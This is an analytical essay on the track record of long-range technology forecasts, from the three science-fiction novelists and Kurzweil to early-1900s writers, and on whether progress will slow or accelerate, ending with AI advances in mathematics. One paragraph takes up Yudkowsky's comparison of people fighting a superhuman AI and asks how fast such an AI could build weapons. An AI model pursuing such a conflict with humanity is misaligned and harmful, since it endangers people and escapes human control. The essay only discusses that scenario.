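| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars. He also expected cars to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein did worst on the predictions that Arb rated difficult, getting one right and 16 wrong.

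Karnofsky calls the three futurists mediocre as a group, but not hopeless. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), the report from Arb, reaches much the same conclusion. Karnofsky has an interest in this conclusion, because he argues that people should take long-range forecasts about AI seriously, and a hopeless record would weaken his argument.

### Kurzweil at 86 percent and at 7 percent

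The software engineer Dan Luu reached a very different conclusion. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored the accuracy of those whose forecasts were old and clear enough to check. Patrick Dixon, a business writer, got 10 percent. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 percent for the first part of *Visions* (1997), in which he expected new kinds of computer to make the microprocessor obsolete by 2020. Several others, including Alvin Toffler, had written too vaguely to score.

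Luu judged 4 of 59 predictions by Ray Kurzweil correct, or 7 percent, although many articles give his accuracy as 86 percent. The higher figure comes from the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded a school with Kurzweil. Diamandis counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two out. Luu worked from the list of predictions that Diamandis had cited. Volunteers from the website LessWrong had also rated predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999, bringing the number of assessments of his record to at least five.

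| Scorer | Forecasts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Diamandis | 147 made since the 1990s | 86% right or nearly right |
| Volunteers, 2013 | Made in 1999 for 2009 | True and false about equal |
| Volunteers, 2020 | Made in 1999 for 2019 | False ahead of true by almost 3 to 1 |
| Luu, from the 2020 volunteers' votes | The same, 105 in all | 3% true, 30% false |
| Luu | The list Diamandis cited | 7% right |

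The third and fourth rows use the same votes. The volunteers could call a prediction true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or say that they couldn't decide. Karnofsky compared all the true and weakly true votes with all the false and weakly false ones. Luu objects that the volunteers chose which predictions to skip, so vote totals don't show what share of the predictions came true. Luu therefore averaged the votes for each prediction and found that only three averages were close enough to "true" to count. The objection is sound, but an average gets that close only if nearly all the voters agree, so this method counts few predictions as either true or false.

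Luu blames Kurzweil's misses on the belief that exponential growth always continues. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. By Luu's figures, it was rising by 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be safe ones, for example that cochlear implants would be in wide use by 2019.

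Strict scoring explains only part of the gap between the two assessments. Even with every ambiguous case counted as wrong, the three novelists score 28 to 40 percent, several times Kurzweil's score, and Luu accepts that they did much better than the futurists on Wikipedia's list. The rest of the gap comes from the choice of people and from what each scorer accepts as a prediction. Luu would also have excluded or marked wrong many of the items that Arb marked right.

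For contrast, Luu cites people with deep knowledge of their field, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions from 2004 right, and the executives who wrote Microsoft's internal memos in the 1990s. Luu admits choosing them from memory because they had done well, which is a poor way to find out what makes forecasts accurate. Most of Yegge's predictions were also for only five to ten years ahead.

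Karnofsky and Luu are partly answering different questions. Karnofsky asks whether long-range forecasts are worth anything, and getting 40 percent of hard questions right would be enough for that. Luu asks whether anyone should rely on a forecaster who is right at most 40 percent of the time, and usually the answer is no. Luu is right that Karnofsky's choices tend to favor the forecasters. But nobody knows how hard the questions were, so we can't tell from a score of 7 or 40 percent how much skill a forecaster had.

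### One forecast, several verdicts

Scorers can disagree even when a forecast has a number and a date. A 1972 forecast had carbon dioxide in the air reaching 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. The forecast is wrong by Luu's method, which takes forecasts as written, but right under Mullins's rule, which allows a 28-year forecast to miss by eight years.

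In scoring forecasts, wording causes more trouble than arithmetic. In *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke wrote that surgeons would certainly one day operate "a world away from their patients", and that every hospital would be able to call on the best specialists. Clarke gave no date, so Arb used 1997 and marked the forecast wrong, with the comment "Rare and dodgy". In 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. Kott and Perconti's rule would count the forecast as right because the capability exists, but a scorer who required every hospital to have it would still mark it wrong.

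Heinlein predicted in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years later, but Arb marked the prediction wrong. It took Heinlein to mean travel for ordinary people, since the passage describes an elderly aunt with a bad heart who has moved to the Moon. Arb kept its verdict after a reader objected. Both readings are reasonable, so the prediction could be scored as either a striking success or a failure.

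A forecast's score also depends on when it is judged. In a 1986 book about life in 2019, Clarke wrote that computers able to write programs would force thousands of programmers to retrain. Arb marked that wrong. Language models have since learned to program, and a scorer in 2026 would more likely say he had set the date too early.

In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used a language model, OpenAI's o1, to do the scoring. Arb had extracted 14 predictions from one newspaper article by Asimov, and the model extracted 15. Ten of Arb's predictions had a match in the model's list, and seven of those ten received the same score from both. With only ten pairs, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. Spicer had also adjusted the instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, and the model still tended to mark more harshly. An earlier model, GPT-4o,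 found anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article on different runs. Deciding how many forecasts a text contains is a matter of judgement, and the percentage judged correct depends on that count.

### What the old forecasts left out

Muehlhauser reviewed most of these studies for Open Philanthropy in 2019 and concluded that we can learn very little from scores like these. The most visible fault is vague wording in the forecasts. RAND's 1964 report predicted that weather forecasts would become "reliable" between 1972 and 1988, but did not define how accurate they had to be. Mullins's researchers recorded how much they had to interpret each forecast before they could check it, and 41 percent needed a moderate amount of interpretation or a lot.

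Precise forecasts can also become impossible to check. Several in Mullins's collection concern Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, which no longer exist. One from 1967 predicted how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, but the two sources researchers found gave different figures, and one included only people 15 and older.

A bigger problem is that few of the old documents gave probabilities, and words such as "likely" mean very different things to different readers. Suppose two forecasters each get half their predictions right. If one claimed 90 percent confidence and the other 50, the first was badly overconfident and the second was perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happened as often as the stated probabilities implied. Karnofsky replies that overconfidence is a separate failing, and that people who claimed too much may still have had real insight. That is a fair point, but it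 means that judging their insight depends entirely on how hard the predictions were.

A baseline measures how difficult the forecasts were. Anyone can be right every time by making easy forecasts, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. To show skill, a forecaster must beat a simple baseline, such as a poll of educated people or an extension of the existing trend, on the same questions. Arb rated difficulty from 1 to 5, but its scorers had to guess in 2022 what had seemed obvious in 1960. Knowing how things turned out probably made the successes look easier than they were, and perhaps made the failures look sillier.

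Muehlhauser adds that forecasters had little reason to be careful when nobody planned to check their forecasts. Nobody assigned methods at random, so a difference in results between two methods may come from the topics they were applied to or the people who used them, as with the three trend documents in Mullins's collection.

### A study that would settle it

One experiment Muehlhauser would like to see could directly test the rival views of foresight. Its organisers would write several hundred questions about technology, each with a measure, a date, a named data source and a substitute in case that source disappears. They would ask each question for 10, 25 and 50 years ahead and assign the questions at random to teams using different methods. One team would extend trends, another would reason from physics, and a third would pool expert opinion. Every answer would be a probability, graded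 with the Brier score, which rewards forecasters for giving the probabilities they actually believe.

The organisers would also collect baselines on the day the forecasts are made, since nobody can reconstruct them later. These would include a poll of the public, a mechanical extension of each trend and a forecast that nothing will change. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) suggests comparing types of question, because whether the United States will exist in ten years is far easier to foresee than who will be its president. It also proposes a model that predicts accuracy from how far ahead a forecast looks. Having three dates for each question would make this possible.

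The study would need about 370 forecasts from each method to have an 80 percent chance of telling a method that is right 45 percent of the time from one that is right 35 percent of the time. Mullins had 61 expert forecasts. The study would need more if the forecasts share assumptions, because one mistake about the price of oil can make twenty forecasts wrong at once.

Two projects have recorded long-range forecasts with clear questions and stated probabilities. *Forecasting Our World in Data* describes predictions that the forecasting site Metaculus gathered from 20 professional forecasters and the public, looking up to a century ahead, on measures that Our World in Data tracks. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a tournament in which specialists and skilled generalists gave probabilities for threats to humanity and argued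 about them for four months, though neither group changed the other's views much. Both projects now depend on somebody keeping the records and checking the forecasts decades from now.

A faster version would use forecasts from old documents. Two teams would score the same forecasts separately under written rules, publish how often they disagreed, and compare the forecasts with a trend extended from data available at the time, as the hindcasts of costs did. Language models could greatly reduce the work. Arb's project took about eight weeks of one person's work, five of them spent collecting texts. But this method can't recover probabilities that the forecasters never wrote down.

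Even the full experiment would miss technologies nobody had thought of if it only asked questions. To measure how much it missed, the organisers would need a new panel at each checking date to list the most important technologies of the previous 10, 25 or 50 years without seeing the original questions. They would then calculate the share that no question had mentioned.

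## What people who wrote about the next hundred years missed

Readers can now do a rough version of this check on old writing about the distant future by looking for the technologies it left out. Five writers between 1900 and 1931 described the world fifty or a hundred years ahead in enough detail to test. Watkins (1900), in *What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years*, asked American scholars and scientists what would happen in their own fields by 2001 and published the answers in the *Ladies' Home Journal*. Playing in the World Game's *Predictions from 1900* reprints them. The novelist H. G. Wells (1902), in *Anticipations*, worked alone and explained his reasoning. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane (1924), in *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*, expanded a paper he had read to a Cambridge society in February 1923. Lord Birkenhead, who wrote *The World in 2030* (1930), was a lawyer and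 politician with little scientific background. Winston Churchill looked only fifty years ahead in his magazine essay *Fifty Years Hence* (1931), which is available from Teaching American History.

These five opinions are not independent. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction entry *Birkenhead, The Earl of* describes Birkenhead as much influenced by Haldane's biology. Birkenhead and Churchill both wrote that 50,000 tons of water held enough atomic energy to push Ireland into the Atlantic, and that somebody still had to find the match to light the bonfire. One may have borrowed from the other, or both may have had the same adviser, so their agreement is weak evidence.

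### Ten forecasts and what became of them

The table gives two forecasts from each writer and shows separately when someone first did what was predicted and how people used it.

| Forecast | Expected | First done | Used as described? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watkins: telephoning Chicago from the middle of the Atlantic | by 2001 | 1929 | Yes, and far more widely |
| Watkins: parcels arriving at home by pneumatic tube | by 2001 | Mail tubes ran in New York from 1897 | No, vans deliver them |
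| Wells: wide motor roads that keep opposing traffic apart | about 1910 | 1920s and 1930s | Yes |
| Wells: a successful aeroplane | very probably before 1950 | 1903 | In war, but he ruled out air travel as serious transport |
| Haldane: wind power for England, stored as hydrogen | about 2323 | Wind supplied about 30% of British electricity by 2024 | Yes, with little hydrogen so far |
| Haldane: a child grown outside the womb | 1951 | Not yet | |
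| Birkenhead: energy from the atom | before 2030 | 1942 | In power stations, but not in tiny engines |
| Birkenhead: national votes counted within 20 minutes of a debate | by 2030 | Possible for decades | No |
| Churchill: chicken meat grown without the chicken | by 1981 | On sale in Singapore in 2020 | Hardly at all |
| Churchill: seeing and joining a conversation in a distant room | by 1981 | 1936, between Berlin and Leipzig | Yes, but only after about 2000 |

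The writers were mostly right about what would become possible, since everything in the table except the artificial womb now is. A different choice of ten predictions would look worse, because Watkins's experts also predicted strawberries as large as apples, the extermination of mosquitoes and an alphabet without C, X or Q.

Forecasts that named a particular date are a better test of timing than those that set a deadline such as "before 2030", which is easy to beat. In a single lecture, Haldane made fun of Wells for being "singularly modest" about aeroplanes, then predicted wind power about three hundred years too late and the artificial womb at least 75 years too early.

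His reasons explain both errors fairly well. He expected people to turn to wind power when the coalfields ran out, which he thought would take centuries. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024 with plenty of coal still underground, because of cheaper turbines and climate policy. For the artificial womb, he relied on a biologist who had kept rabbit embryos alive in serum for some days in 1913. He imagined scientists solving the problem of nourishing a human embryo in four years, but it remains unsolved a century later.

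Most of the other forecasts about biology were also too early. Birkenhead thought it fairly certain that epidemics would be gone by 2030 and expected injections to keep people vigorous at 120. Haldane had one clear success, predicting that doctors would be able to treat the effects of the menopause once chemists could isolate and synthesise the substance whose loss causes it. Chemists isolated an oestrogen in 1929, and hormone treatment was on sale in the United States by 1942.

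### What people had long wished for

Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* divides inventions and discoveries into the expected, such as cars, flying machines, submarines, spaceships and robots, and the unexpected, such as X-rays, nuclear energy, radio, electronics and photography. According to The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, Clarke sorted them by asking whether a brilliant inventor of the past, such as Leonardo da Vinci, would understand what the thing did or be completely baffled by it. He apparently used no data, according to the same article, so the list is one well-informed person's judgement.

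The five writers mostly fit this pattern. They described all the machines that people had wanted for centuries, while nobody before 1895 had described X-rays. But Watkins's experts also predicted wireless telephones and moving pictures sent across the world, which depend on radio and electronics. Heinrich Hertz had demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and newspapers were already sending photographs short distances by telegraph. The experts also said doctors would watch a living heart by "rays of invisible light", five years after the discovery of X-rays. An invention therefore moves from the unexpected list to the expected one once somebody discovers the principle behind it.

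People's wish for a thing is poor evidence that they will get it. Clarke's expected column also includes immortality, invisibility, teleportation and telepathy.

Forecasts could be wrong even about machines people had long wanted. Submarines had existed in some form for centuries, yet Wells wrote that his imagination "refuses to see any sort of submarine doing anything but suffocate its crew". The Spectator (1901) also foresaw "no particular effect to be produced by submarine boats". In September 1914 one German submarine sank three British cruisers in about an hour and a half, and submarines sank some 5,000 merchant ships over the whole war. Wells had judged submarines by the cramped, half-blind boats of 1901. Watkins's experts came much closer, imagining submarines that could stay under for days and destroy a whole navy.

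The Technium adds the computer designer Danny Hillis's idea that people expect inventions they can picture. On this view, the biggest surprises will come from forces nobody can see. This idea fits X-rays and nuclear energy better than it fits the other things the five writers missed.

### Enlarging the present

The easiest way to imagine the future is to make something familiar bigger or faster. Watkins's experts did this with the ocean liner, expecting electric ships to cross from New York to Liverpool in two days on a film of air. The film of air was a good guess, since hovercraft use the same principle and carried passengers across the English Channel from 1968. But travellers in a hurry had already moved to aeroplanes, which by the late 1950s carried more people across the Atlantic than ships did. The experts had said that airships would not compete with ships for passengers. They also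 expected pneumatic tubes, which carried mail under several cities in 1900, to reach every home.

Wells noticed that engineers make this mistake too. Early railway builders put their locomotives on existing tramways, whose width suited a cart that one horse could pull. As a result, railway carriages were still cramped in 1901, and Wells called the railways horse-waggons drawn by "pumping-engines upon wheels".

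He had made the mistake himself about London. Because its population had grown about sevenfold in a century, he assumed it would do so again and filled the future city with gigantic tenements. Another sevenfold rise would have given London about 45 million people by 2001.

In *Anticipations* he asked instead what limits the size of a city. He assumed that people will spend at most an hour travelling each way to work. The city can then reach as far from its centre as people travel in an hour, and its area is

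area = π × (speed × 1 hour)²

In an hour, a person walking at 4 miles an hour can reach any point in an area of about 50 square miles. At 30 miles an hour, the area is about 2,800 square miles, or 56 times as large. Wells concluded that faster transport would spread cities out, and that by 2000 a Londoner might live almost anywhere south of Nottingham and east of Exeter.

He was right about the direction, but whether he was right about the numbers depends on what counts as London. He thought it fairly safe to say that the city's population would go well over 20 million. Greater London had about 7 million people in 2001, or about 20.6 million with the two neighbouring regions included.

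His account of land war was better still, and he again reached it by asking what had changed. He reasoned that rifles and guns had become so accurate that armies could no longer charge in the open. He predicted a duel all along the frontier, with lines of trenches, men living for weeks under shellfire, and a commander at a telephone far behind. This is a fair description of France from 1914 to 1918. He had less to reason from when he turned to fighting in the air, and he pictured steerable balloons with steel prows ramming one another like warships.

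### Lacking the concept

Churchill wrote in 1931 that if the hydrogen in a pound of water combined to form helium, it would drive a thousand-horsepower engine for a year. His figure is right. A pound of water contains about 50 grams of hydrogen, and fusion turns 0.7 percent of that, or 0.35 grams, into energy. By E = mc² this is 3.2 × 10^13 joules, and the engine needs 2.4 × 10^13. Physicists could therefore calculate how much energy was there without knowing how to release it. Langworth's *How Churchill Saw the Future* quotes an earlier essay in which Churchill wondered whether a bomb no bigger than an orange might have the force of a thousand tons of cordite. The plutonium at the centre of the Nagasaki bomb was about that size and released the energy of some 20,000 tons of TNT, although the whole weapon weighed more than four tons.

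Haldane knew much the same physics as Churchill but doubted that atomic energy would ever be profitable, on "thermodynamical grounds" that he did not explain. Neither man could have settled the question, because nobody had yet thought of a neutron chain reaction. Hydrogen, the fuel Churchill had in mind, turned out to be much harder to use than uranium. The first hydrogen bomb exploded in 1952, and no fusion plant sells electricity yet.

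The largest omission is the general-purpose computer, which appears nowhere in Watkins's list, Haldane's lecture or Churchill's essay. These writers lacked an idea that Alan Turing set out in 1936, that one machine could do any calculation if given the right instructions. The novelty of electronics, which Clarke's list would give as the reason, can't fully explain the omission, because by 1923 radios contained electronic valves, the same kind of part engineers used to build ENIAC in the 1940s.

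Two of the writers considered how to replace workers who tend machines. Churchill thought scientists might, within fifty years, grow human beings under glass with deliberately stunted minds, who could look after a machine and want nothing else. He called them robots, and according to the International Churchill Society (2013) his main inspiration was Karel Čapek's play about artificial workers. Birkenhead described a similar creature but thought industry would become too productive to need it. Both correctly saw that somebody would want obedient, tireless workers to tend machines, but without the concept of software they could imagine only a living being doing the job.

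Haldane's medical forecasts had the same weakness. He thought doctors were unlikely to defeat tuberculosis by attacking the microbe, as Louis Pasteur's followers had tried, and should study the patient instead. Twenty years later researchers discovered streptomycin, which cured tuberculosis by killing the microbe. Haldane's rule was to predict only practical advances that recent scientific work already foreshadowed. This kept his forecasts sober, but it also excluded antibiotics, because Alexander Fleming did not discover penicillin until 1928.

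### What people do when something becomes cheap

Clarke thought the car was easy to imagine, since anyone could picture a carriage without a horse. According to The Technium, he thought it was much harder to imagine what would follow once everybody had one, such as vast parking lots and drive-through restaurants.

Watkins's experts foresaw cheap cars and a move to the suburbs, and expected the trip from home to office to take a few minutes. In 2000 the average American took about 25 minutes to get to work. A household that buys a car and moves out of town has a quick journey, but when millions do the same, they fill the roads, move farther out, and lose the time they saved. Wells avoided this mistake by assuming that people would keep spending about as long on the journey and use the extra speed to live farther away.

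Watkins's experts expected newspapers to print photographs of a battle in China within an hour of the fighting, and newspapers did eventually print pictures that fast. But the experts were thinking of photographs expensive enough to be reserved for events as important as a battle. Taking and sending a photograph now costs almost nothing, and people take more than a trillion a year, mostly of one another and of everyday things.

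In 1931, Churchill warned that forecasters can foresee inventions with some confidence but can only guess how people will react to them. He guessed that wireless telephones and television would make cities unnecessary, because people would rarely need to meet. Video calls are now cheap and good, yet a larger share of the world's people live in cities than in 1931.

Birkenhead expected cheap production to reduce work to an hour or two a day. United Press Association's *Amazing Forecasts*, a news cable from April 1930, summed this up as one week of work for every three weeks of leisure. Output per hour has since grown several times over in rich countries, but people have taken most of the gain as more goods and services. Full-time employees in most of those countries still work 35 to 40 hours a week.

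Comfort matters as well as price. Wells doubted that flying would ever seriously change transport, partly because people are land animals who get sick and giddy. Airlines now carry nearly five billion passengers a year, in pressurised cabins that fly above most of the weather.

### Whether people today are equally blind

People in 1900 could imagine part of the present. Between them, the five writers described mobile telephones, television, motorways, trench warfare, wind power and atomic energy, but they missed computers, antibiotics and genetic engineering. If the next century is similar, careful writers today could describe a fair share of the capabilities people will have by 2126, but would still miss some of the most important.

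Even this may be too generous, because the five are not typical. People still read them because they were unusually good or became famous for other reasons, while most forecasts published in 1900 are forgotten. There is also a bias in the other direction. The Saturday Evening Post (2011) points out that a marvel seems inevitable after it arrives, so people give little credit to whoever foresaw it.

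Physics is much more complete now than it was in 1900. Physicists then could not explain why the Sun shines, why copper conducts electricity and glass does not, or why each element gives off its own pattern of light. Quantum theory and nuclear physics have since explained all three. The largest remaining puzzles, such as dark matter and the behaviour of gravity inside black holes, concern things that engineers would find very hard to use. Another surprise like X-rays or nuclear energy therefore seems less likely in the next century than it was in the last.

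People in 1900 had reasons for confidence too. In 1894 the American physicist Albert Michelson said it seemed probable that physicists had firmly established most of the great underlying principles. Physicists discovered X-rays the next year, radioactivity the year after and the electron in 1897. Their situation differed from today's, because in 1894 they knew of questions about ordinary matter that they could not answer. Still, Michelson's example is a good reason not to treat today's confidence as certainty.

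A more serious objection is that knowing all the laws of physics would prevent only some of the misses. Streptomycin, the first computers and the first transfers of genes between organisms required no new laws of nature. People had to think of new ways to use matter whose basic laws they already knew, and such ideas show no sign of running out. So the five writers' record is probably still a fair guide to how much a forecaster will miss, even if no new laws remain to be found.

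The world now has around nine million researchers, compared with probably fewer than a hundred thousand in 1900. Many more of the next century's ideas may therefore already be in print, as Tsiolkovsky's rocket was in 1903. But more researchers will also produce more ideas that nobody has had yet, so it is unclear whether the next century is easier to foresee than the last one was.

Psychologists have tested whether people generally underestimate future change. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published studies of more than 19,000 adults. They asked some people how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others how much they expected to change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The researchers called this the end of history illusion. Critics object that people may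 exaggerate how much they have changed, and that someone who can't tell which way their tastes will change may sensibly predict no change. The finding also concerns people's views of themselves, whereas those who wrote about the next century did not expect technology to stand still. Birkenhead expected at least as much change as in the previous century, and Churchill thought progress would speed up.

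The same inference appears in arguments about AI. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared people fighting a superhuman AI to "the 11th century trying to fight the 21st century". The comparison is fair as a point about ignorance, since no general in 1900 could have prepared for an atomic bomb. But it assumes the later century's weapons already exist. Twelve years passed between Szilard's idea of a chain reaction and the first atomic bomb, and most of the effort went into factories and experiments. A superhuman AI would also have to build and test its weapons, so the comparison's strength depends on how much faster than people it could do so.

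## Whether progress will slow down or speed up

People who compare the next century with the last usually assume that both will bring the same amount of change. If technology advanced at half its recent pace, 2126 would differ from today about as much as today differs from 1976, when Concorde had just entered service. If it advanced ten times as fast for one decade and at the usual pace for the other nine, the century would bring 190 years' worth of progress. In 1836, 190 years ago, no one had yet opened a commercial telegraph line.

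Most of the evidence for a slowdown comes from economists. Until about 2025, the case for a speed-up consisted mostly of arguments, but measurements of AI now give it some support.

### Gains that come only once

*Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (Gordon, 2012) challenges the usual assumption that economic growth will continue forever. There was virtually no growth before 1750, and Gordon, an American economist, suggests that the progress since then may be "a unique episode in human history".

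Gordon sorts the inventions of those 250 years into three waves. Steam engines and railways came first. Electricity, the petrol engine, running water and modern chemistry followed, mostly between 1870 and 1900, and computers came last. He thinks the second wave mattered most, and that the economy took until about 1970 to absorb it. Many of the second wave's gains can happen only once. Passengers went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet by 1958 and have hardly gone faster since. Heating and air conditioning brought homes to a comfortable temperature all year, which leaves little room for further improvement.

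American income per person grew by 1.9 percent a year from 1860 to 2007, and Gordon's best-known forecast is that growth will fall to half that rate or less. Over a century, 1.9 percent a year multiplies income by 6.6, and half that rate multiplies it by 2.6. The forecast does not depend on the argument above, because it assumes that innovation continues as it did in the two decades before 2007 and then subtracts the effects of six "headwinds", including an ageing population, debt and inequality. These would make people poorer than they might have been but would not limit what their machines could do. A later paper, *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?* (Gordon, 2018), attributes only half of the recent slowdown in American growth to productivity.

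Gordon also asks audiences whether they would rather keep everything invented before 2002, including running water and indoor toilets, or keep everything invented since but give up the water and toilets. According to the Bush Center, audiences laugh because the answer is so obvious. But people would choose running water over the inventions of almost any single decade, so their answer is weak evidence that invention has slowed.

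The argument about one-time gains has a similar weakness. Gordon can list the gains people have already used up, but not the ones nobody has thought of yet. A few weeks after he published the paper in August 2012, a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which started the current wave of AI.

### More researchers for the same improvement

Better evidence for a slowdown comes from counting researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity, the rate of technical improvement divided by research effort. It estimates effort by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker.

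Computer chips are the clearest example Bloom and colleagues give of falling research productivity. Doubling the density of components on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covers an earlier draft of the paper, reports that research productivity falls by about 6.8 percent a year, so it halves every ten years. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in crops, medicine and the economy as a whole. American research effort has grown by about 4.3 percent a year since the 1930s, a 23-fold increase, but the economy's productivity growth has not sped up. Nintil, a blog on science and technology, mentions a follow-up study that used the same method outside the United States and also found a decline.

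Part of the decline in research productivity for chips comes from the choice of units. Doubling the density of a processor meant adding about 2,300 transistors in 1971 and billions in 2014. Density rose about three-million-fold between those years, and measured in transistors, each researcher was adding over a hundred thousand times more in 2014 than in 1971. Percentages are still the better unit here, because forecasters extend trends in percentages, and companies had to keep hiring researchers to keep Moore's law going at a constant percentage.

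### Papers that change the subject

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, looked for a slowdown in research and invention by scoring 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on how later work cites them. A later paper counts +1 if it cites the new paper but none of the older work in its reference list, because the later author no longer needs that older work. It counts −1 if it cites both and 0 if it cites only the older work. The score is the average. If 30 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 50 cite only the older work, the score is (30 − 20)/100, or 0.10.

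Between 1945 and 2010 the average disruptiveness score of papers fell by more than 90 percent in every broad field. In 2024 Holst and colleagues challenged the method. If a database has no reference list for a paper, it cannot show which later papers also cite that paper's sources, so every later citation counts as +1 and the paper gets the highest possible score. Missing lists are much more common among old records, and Holst and colleagues argued that they cause most of the decline. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains after removing papers without reference lists.

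The score also depends on how many references authors include. Reference lists have grown much longer, so a later paper is more likely to cite both the new work and the old, even if the new work is as original as ever. The score is therefore weaker evidence than the count of chip researchers, whose output engineers can measure.

### Arguments for a speed-up

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, that people would soon build machines more intelligent than themselves. He wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." Because designing machines takes intelligence, these machines would design better ones, and each generation would arrive sooner than the last. The statistician I. J. Good had made the same argument in 1965. Its weak point is the claim that each generation would arrive sooner. Later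 machines would be better designers, but if Bloom and colleagues are right, they would also face harder problems.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Ray Kurzweil argued from history that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. If the pace in 2000 is 1, it is 2 at the end of the first decade, 4 at the end of the second and 1,024 at the end of the tenth. Adding up the ten figures and multiplying by ten years gives 20,460. Using the pace at the start of each decade would give half as much.

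On Kurzweil's view, technology in 2026 should be advancing about six times as fast as in 2000. But the prices of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts fell at roughly constant rates. Kurzweil's poor record as a forecaster is another reason to doubt his view.

In a 2000 paper, Robin Hanson fitted the growth of the world economy with a series of steady rates, each much faster than the one before.

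| Period | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|
| Hunting | about 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 909 years |
| Industry | about 6.3 years |

In Hanson's series, the change from hunting to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the change to industry made it about 140 times faster. His fitted curve gives the industrial economy a doubling time of 6.3 years, which another change of similar size would shorten to between 9 and 16 days. The world economy grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in 23 years, and starting from that figure gives a new doubling time of one to two months. Two transitions are very few to extrapolate from, and the early figures rely on guesses about how many people were alive. But growth has sped up greatly before, so a forecaster should not treat the recent rate as fixed.

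William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while they estimate that the work AI systems can do is growing more than twentyfold a year, over 500 times as fast. AI still does a small share of all research, so its growth hardly affects the total. Once AI does about as much research as people do, total research effort would start growing at close to AI's rate.

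### One equation for both sides

Economists such as Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, use a single equation that can produce either outcome:

yearly growth of A = a × S^p × A^(−b)

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and a is a constant. The exponent p is usually less than 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent b measures how much harder it gets to find ideas as technology advances.

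We can compare b with p using the figures on researchers. For growth to hold steady, S^p has to rise as fast as A^b, so p times the growth rate of S must equal b times the growth rate of A. Chip density grew by about 35 percent a year and research effort by about 6.8 percent, so b is about 0.2 times p. In the American economy, productivity grew by about 1.7 percent a year and research effort by about 4.3 percent. Growth was also slowing, so b is at least 2.5 times p, and Bloom and colleagues estimate it at about 3 times p.

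If research effort stops rising, A^b increases by the same amount every year, and technology's growth rate falls toward zero. If b is 3 and technology now advances by 1 percent a year, A³ is four times as large after a century. A is then only 1.6 times as large, compared with 2.7 times at a steady 1 percent, and it grows by a quarter of a percent a year. Research effort could stop rising without any decline in talent. It has grown partly because a larger share of people went into research, and that share cannot rise for ever. The United Nations also expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s.

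Now suppose that machines do the research and that S rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes

yearly growth of A = constant × A^(p − b)

If p is greater than b, each advance makes the next one come faster. The equation then reaches infinity on a definite date, as Stine's speed curve does, so something outside the equation has to slow growth before then. If p is smaller than b, growth still fades, but more slowly. By the figures above, p is well above b for chips and well below it for the economy as a whole. Vinge and Gordon could therefore both be right about different things.

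MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim could be true even if p is no greater than b, because people can also build more machines. In the equation, progress over any period depends only on the sum of S^p over its years. If p is 1 and effort keeps growing by 4.3 percent a year, the next century's effort will total about 1,700 times this year's. Doing that much in ten years would take 170 times today's effort from the first day, or effort that slightly more than doubles every year. If p is 0.5, making the century's progress in ten years would take about 1,200 times today's effort from the first day. AI research effort that grew twentyfold a year would reach either level within three years of matching the human total.

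The claim follows easily if AI labour can fully replace human researchers, and the dispute is about whether it can. The equation treats research as one activity that more thinking always speeds up, and it leaves out work such as drug trials and construction.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the best field for testing the effect of more thinking, because mathematicians need no laboratory. AI transformed it in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. In November an Anthropic employee, Levent Alpöge, and the company's internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

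In October OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released results on 372 of about 4,000 open math problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the 372 were full solutions and another 27 percent solved special cases. Only 21 percent were counterexamples, which are often easier to find than proofs. The work was also cheap, with computing costs that the paper puts at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result.

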